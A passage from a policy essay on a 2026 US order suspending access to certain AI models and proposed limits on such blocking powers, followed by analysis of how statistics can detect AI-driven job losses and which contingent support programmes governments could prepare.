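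Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different account. It said the company had seen the method reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any such trick. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Without an agreed test or threshold, outsiders could not tell which side was right about the danger.

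The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the order applied to every foreigner. The department had also long held that using software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law covered it.

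Rozenshtein (2026) was more generous in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he described the letter as "standardless" and noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier decision to stop working with Anthropic.

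The government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He did not give a test that other companies could apply to their own models.

The order lacked almost every part of a good conditional rule. The demonstration served as a rough measurement, but the government had published no threshold. The same department judged the danger and issued the order, which cut off millions of harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. The order had no expiry date and ended through private negotiation. This doesn't prove that officials acted from spite. A government that sincerely feared an imminent cyberattack would also have moved fast, and Congress had given it no better tool. Rozenshtein concludes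 that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

### Four limits on the power to block

Amodei wants the power limited to his four risks. This limit would stop an official from banning a chatbot for its political opinions, but it would not have prevented the June order, because hacking is one of the four. A rule of equal treatment, which Anthropic's framework also suggests, would have been more useful in that case, because officials would have had to apply the same test to rival models that could find the same flaws.

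Numerical definitions of catastrophe, such as $1 billion or 50 casualties, make it harder to exaggerate a small danger. But they specify only the size of the harm, and its probability matters as much. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to kill 10,000 people. One judge might see a clear risk of more than 50 deaths, while another might decide that the event is too unlikely to justify a ban. A legislature could add a minimum probability, but experts would often disagree about whether a model had reached it. It is also hard to decide whether a danger is "imminent", because a criminal might steal a model this year and use it three years later.

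Court review would make officials explain themselves to someone outside the government's chain of command. It has to be automatic to work well, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may well accept an unlawful order. In June, Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and one of its customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, went to court. Anthropic's framework includes a possible solution for emergencies, a provisional order that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. With a ten-day limit, the June order would have expired on 22 June unless a judge had upheld it. But judges know little about AI and might defer to officials who mention national security.

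A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Its effect depends on which part expires. A June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating AI models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Companies that wanted to keep this protection would have had a reason to negotiate before it ended. If the power to block models expired instead, companies that opposed it could wait, since Congress would have to act to keep it.

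Useful laws can also lapse by accident. The same draft would have renewed legal protections from 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Those protections had broad support, but they expired on 30 September 2025 and were not restored for about six weeks, while the federal government was shut down. A compulsory review avoids this because the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. Regular review suits compute thresholds and test questions, which go out of date quickly. Automatic expiry is better for emergency orders, because the greater danger there is that officials will leave them in place.

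## How can governments prepare for effects on jobs that statistics cannot yet show?

Governments that use the unemployment rate to trigger economic policy could respond late to AI. Most already publish the rate every month, but several hundred thousand Americans could lose their jobs to AI before it rose noticeably. Economists would then argue about whether AI was responsible, as they are already doing over employment among workers in their early twenties.

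### Why the figures arrive late

Some of the delay is in the economy itself, because employers have to start using AI before it can change whom they hire. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the share at about 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that pace, roughly six percentage points a year, half of firms would be using AI in almost five more years.

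These percentages are a rough guide, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for help or the firm has automated its whole call centre. Workers also seem more likely than firms to use AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use it.

Collecting and publishing statistics adds a further delay. The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, in which interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month and ask about a single week. There is no rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the interviews. A larger yearly survey gives more detail about small occupations, but its results come out many months after the interviews.

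### How many lost jobs could go unnoticed?

Because the monthly survey covers a sample of households, the unemployment rate moves a little by chance. The standard error of the monthly change is about 0.12 percentage points. For 90% confidence, statisticians multiply this by 1.645, which gives a margin of about 0.2 points. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so the margin in people is

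0.002 × 170,000,000 = 340,000

AI could push about 340,000 people into unemployment in a month without causing a change that statisticians could distinguish from chance. If it displaced 50,000 workers a month, the increase would take about seven months to become detectable, even if nothing else in the economy changed. People who gave up looking for work would not be counted as unemployed.

Disastrous job losses would show up in the statistics. According to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), unemployment among all workers was 4.1% in June 2026. A rise to 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast, would mean about 10 million more unemployed people.

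Sampling error is much larger for small groups. Suppose the survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 7% of them are unemployed. Their unemployment rate would have to rise by almost two percentage points by the next summer, to nearly 9%, before statisticians could be confident that it had risen. A separate survey of employers measures total jobs more precisely, but it does not record workers' ages or occupations.

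### A gap in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors avoided much of this problem by using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

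Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

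The most specific evidence that AI contributed is that the declines among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use Claude more as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In their longer-running sample, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees halves the fall to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. However, if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people acquire at college, adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

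ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it shows a bigger gap than national surveys do. Klement on Investing's *Graduating in the age of AI* describes a study by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau that found a similar pattern by industry among workers aged 22–24, though some of the trends began during the pandemic.

### Was it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think economists have blamed AI too quickly. Working from home makes it harder to supervise and teach beginners, so a firm with remote staff has a reason to prefer experienced workers. Jobs that people can do from home are also largely jobs that AI can help with. Across occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

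Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at exposure to AI or exposure to remote work alone, an increase of two standard deviations predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered remote work in 2021–2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

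The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, which supports explanations other than AI. But AI and other causes may both have contributed. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made the work easier for AI to do.

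Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the objection with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Adjusting for it alone reduced their estimate only from 18 points to 15. The two teams measured different things, which may explain some of the conflict. The share of hires going to juniors can fall when a firm hires additional senior staff, even if it hires as many juniors as before. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, while the gap in the payroll records kept widening into 2026. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are so closely correlated that few occupations are high on one and low on the other, so modest changes in method can change which one appears responsible.

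### The class of 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22–25 who were looking for work from June to August 2026. It compares those months with the same months in the previous four years, because graduate unemployment rises every summer when a new class leaves college. The Greek news site Reporter.gr puts the summer 2026 rate at 7.3%, higher than in 2025 but within the normal range.

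Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among young graduates relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

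Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a modest effect, because a survey with few recent graduates could miss one. A graduate also stops counting as unemployed once she takes any job. A trained programmer who ends up working in a shop disappears from the exposed occupations in the payroll records but counts as employed in their figures.

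Some graduates seem to be settling for worse jobs. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates used to take. In the version that the Census Bureau published in September 2026, initial employment of the most exposed graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

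Changes other than AI could have contributed to the rise in unemployment among recent graduates. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) suggests that students who learned from home during the pandemic may have gained fewer of the skills employers want. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI. That suggests the job market weakened for everyone, though AI could still have made it worse for graduates.

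On this evidence, young people are finding fewer openings in occupations exposed to AI, and AI probably explains some of the decline, but nobody can say how much. The right remedy depends on the cause. Better mentoring and more days in the office might help beginners if remote work is to blame, but training managers to supervise people at home would do little for them if the cause is AI.

### Why a large effect could look like none at first

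In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a reason not to be reassured by the stable overall figures. A firm usually has to retrain people and redesign its work before it gains much from a major new technology. Official statistics count the cost of this effort but mostly leave out the value of what it creates. Measured productivity therefore understates growth at first and overstates it later, and the gap between measured and true productivity traces a J over time.

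Suppose a firm has 100 employees who together produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI. Output falls to $9 million, so measured output per employee falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something that may be worth more than the lost $1 million. When they finish, the firm produces $12 million with the same staff. Measured productivity then rises by a third, but the true improvement on the original $10 million is only a fifth.

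Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity in 2017 almost 16% above the official level. Their argument is about productivity, so applying it to jobs is an extrapolation. A firm that is reorganising still needs its old staff and may hire extra people to manage the change, so it may not cut jobs until the new system works.

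The history of earlier technologies makes it plausible that AI's effects on jobs will take time to appear. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how the mix of American occupations changed after the arrival of computers, the internet and ChatGPT. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025) reports that after 33 months AI's effect did not look much different from that of the two earlier technologies, both of which went on to change work a great deal.

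But we would also see small early effects if AI never had a large effect. The J-curve is useful to a government only if some observation could count against it. If firms were spending little on retraining and reorganisation, there would be no large hidden investment to explain the missing gains. The J-curve would also be a poor explanation if firms that finished reorganising early still produced no more per worker after five years than similar firms that had waited. A government should set the five-year deadline in advance, because otherwise anyone who believes in the J-curve can keep asking for more time.

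### Better ways to measure

AI companies can see changes in how people use AI long before employers report them in surveys. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by work task and by whether Claude does the task or helps a person do it. Researchers can then look for changes in employment in occupations where automation is common, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did.

The index has serious limits. It covers only one company's customers, and its March 2025 release left out businesses that connect Claude to their own software. A rise in use does not show that anybody lost work. Anthropic also decides what to publish, and Claude does the sorting. Amodei also wants governments to expand their own statistics.

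American employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states do not ask for the worker's occupation. If they did, researchers could follow nearly every programmer or translator in the country without worrying about sampling error. The extra work would be small for firms whose payroll software already stores job titles. The figures would still arrive months late. For faster results, the Stanford researchers are updating their main payroll findings every month, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

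Records of pay and occupation still don't show who uses AI. Governments could add this information by linking a representative survey of AI use to official employment records, as Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did in a Danish study described by Lambert and Schindler. The study found that AI had little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Data from online job platforms can show changes sooner, at least for freelancers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which writing jobs on one platform fell by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, within four months of ChatGPT's release.

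Legislators have also tried asking employers directly. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a federal law that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter.

When reporting layoffs, a company might hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity, or exaggerate it to impress investors. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Even honest reports of layoffs would miss most of the pattern in the ADP records, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. The Hawley–Warner bill partly addresses this by having companies also report jobs they left unfilled because of AI. Comparing those reports with payroll records would show whether companies that blame AI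 hire differently from similar companies that don't.

### Support that grows with the damage

A government can help people who lose work without first establishing why they lost it. Unemployment insurance is an automatic stabiliser, a programme that pays out more when the economy weakens and less when it recovers, without a new vote. If AI displaces no workers, it adds nothing to the programme's cost.

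In June 2026 Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework with different measures for unemployment of roughly 5%, roughly 10%, and an unprecedented level. At 5% it recommends wage insurance, training grants, incentives to keep staff, and wider use of investment accounts. At 10% it prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance, with help for particular industries and basic needs. At the unprecedented level it considers basic income and new taxes. It does not estimate what the measures would cost.

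An unemployment rate of 5% would be ordinary, only 0.9 points above the June figure. A mild recession could cause it, so measures for that level should be worth having even if AI plays no part in the increase. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income, since people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

An independent proposal uses the change in unemployment instead of its level. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm suggested sending money to every household when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The payments would total about 0.7% of national output, or roughly $200 billion today. They would cost nothing until the rate rose that far, but a rise from any cause would trigger them, whether or not it came from AI or a recession. The US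 rate crossed the threshold in July 2024, and no recession followed.

Sahm designed her proposal for sudden downturns, and it could miss a slow one. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points (about 680,000 people) every year, the rate would never rise half a point above its recent low. Unemployment would eventually reach a fixed threshold such as Anthropic's 5%, so the two approaches work better together.

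In the United States, unemployment insurance generally pays people who have recently earned wages, so a graduate who never found a first job gets nothing. The early evidence of harm is strongest for these graduates. Expanding benefits for laid-off workers would not reach them, but paying employers part of a beginner's wages might.

Wage insurance covers part of the drop in pay when a worker loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If her pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and the insurance covers half the difference, she gets $7,500 a year. The United States has tried this for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner and, on their estimates, paid for itself. A programme open to all displaced workers would cost money even if AI displaced no one, because people lose jobs for many reasons. If a million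 people a year qualified for an average of $5,000 each, it would cost $5 billion a year before any savings. Limiting it to workers displaced by AI would cost less, but officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused.

Retention incentives, such as a tax credit for employers who avoid layoffs, are the most likely to waste money. Suppose the government pays $2,000 for each of 10 million workers, and only 100,000 of them would otherwise have lost their jobs. The credit costs $20 billion, or $200,000 for each job it saves. If AI threatened no jobs, all of it would go to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. Paying only when a firm cuts hours instead of jobs, as Germany does in recessions, avoids much of this waste. Either method can also keep people in occupations that will disappear.

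Amodei would readily accept such costs and inefficiencies because he expects productivity gains from AI to offset them. That makes sense if he is right, but if the gains don't arrive, they can't offset a credit that employers have already claimed. This is a reason to start expensive incentives only after unemployment rises.

For lasting displacement, Anthropic suggests giving people a share of the income that AI brings to owners of capital. Some existing accounts meant to do this can hold only index funds, and Anthropic's framework would let them hold stakes in AI companies. The stakes would insure savers against AI profits rising while wages fall. But they would also send public savings to companies such as Anthropic, and savers would lose money if AI shares crashed. Depositing $1,000 for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States every year would cost $3.6 billion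 a year. The children would keep the money whatever happened to jobs, but the deposits would not help people already working, such as a 45-year-old translator.

Basic income is far more expensive. Paying $12,000 a year to about 270 million adults would cost over $3.2 trillion a year. Amodei would pay for such support with taxes on relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains. Much of the US government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, and that revenue would shrink just as more people needed help, so it is worth working out early how to tax AI profits. Legislators could tax only profits above a high threshold, so the tax would raise and cost very little if profits never reached it.

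| Policy | When it pays | Cost if AI displaces nobody | Who gets little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded unemployment insurance | When more people lose jobs | None from AI; more in ordinary recessions | Graduates who never had a job |
| Sahm's payments | After a half-point rise in unemployment | None until the rate rises; then about $200 billion | Victims of a slow decline |
| Wage insurance | When a worker takes a worse-paid job | $5 billion a year in the example | People who find no job |
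| Retention credit | At once, unless tied to unemployment | $20 billion in the example | People looking for a first job |
| Accounts for newborns | Decades later | $3.6 billion a year, which the children keep | Today's workers |
| Basic income | After lasting mass displacement | None if it never starts | Depends on the amount |

Anthropic also pledged $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for research into promising policies and $150 million for a fellowship for people early in their careers. The total is about half a percent of its annualised revenue. The research money could be valuable, since trials of wage insurance or hiring subsidies would show which work before a government has to pay for them nationally.

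### Can economic policy wait for the effects?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base economic policy on observed effects and to let AI capability guide only safety policy. The evidence on young workers so far supports this advice. A government that had paid to retrain every worker exposed to AI in 2023 would have spent most of the money on experienced workers, whose employment then held steady or grew.

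But Sarma and colleagues also warn that the means of responding take years to build, so a government that waits for displacement before starting would leave workers unprotected. They mention money for enhanced unemployment insurance, capacity for retraining, and portable benefits, which stay with workers when they change jobs. Language models, including ones made by Anthropic and OpenAI, generated the review's main text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its argument has to be judged on its merits, and experience supports it on this point.

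When the pandemic closed much of the American economy in 2020, old state computer systems struggled to process the surge in unemployment claims. Congress added a flat $600 to everyone's weekly benefits, partly because many states could not quickly calculate a share of each person's previous wages. Most recipients could get more than they had earned before, while others waited weeks for any money. Better computer systems would have made the emergency law fairer and cheaper.

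Suppose AI displaces 50,000 workers a month, and the government notices after seven months. If Congress then takes 17 months to pass a law, as it did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and the states need six more months to set up payments, 1.5 million people will have lost their jobs before the first payment. If the law and the payment systems already exist when the government notices, payments can start after about 350,000 people have lost their jobs.

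A government can therefore follow the advice and heed the warning by preparing now and letting the size of any payments depend on what later happens to jobs and wages. The preparation can include modernising benefit systems, running trials and passing laws that take effect only under specified conditions. Even if AI displaces nobody, the improved systems will be useful in the next recession.

This arrangement is weakest if AI automates many kinds of office work at once. Sarma and colleagues accept that displacement could then be too sudden and widespread for retraining to help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Governments therefore also need a warning sign based on what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering slow timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Officials could also test at that point whether their benefit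 systems could handle millions of claims. Reaching that point would be a poor reason to start payments, because it would not show that anyone had lost a job.

Preparing the money for unemployment payments is harder than preparing the software. If unemployment reached 10%, paying each of the 10 million additional unemployed people $400 a week would cost about $208 billion a year. A government could borrow this money more easily if it had kept its debt lower beforehand, but keeping debt lower means higher taxes or less spending now. If the job losses never came, taxpayers would get some of their money back through lower interest payments on the debt, but people who had needed the spending that was cut might get nothing.
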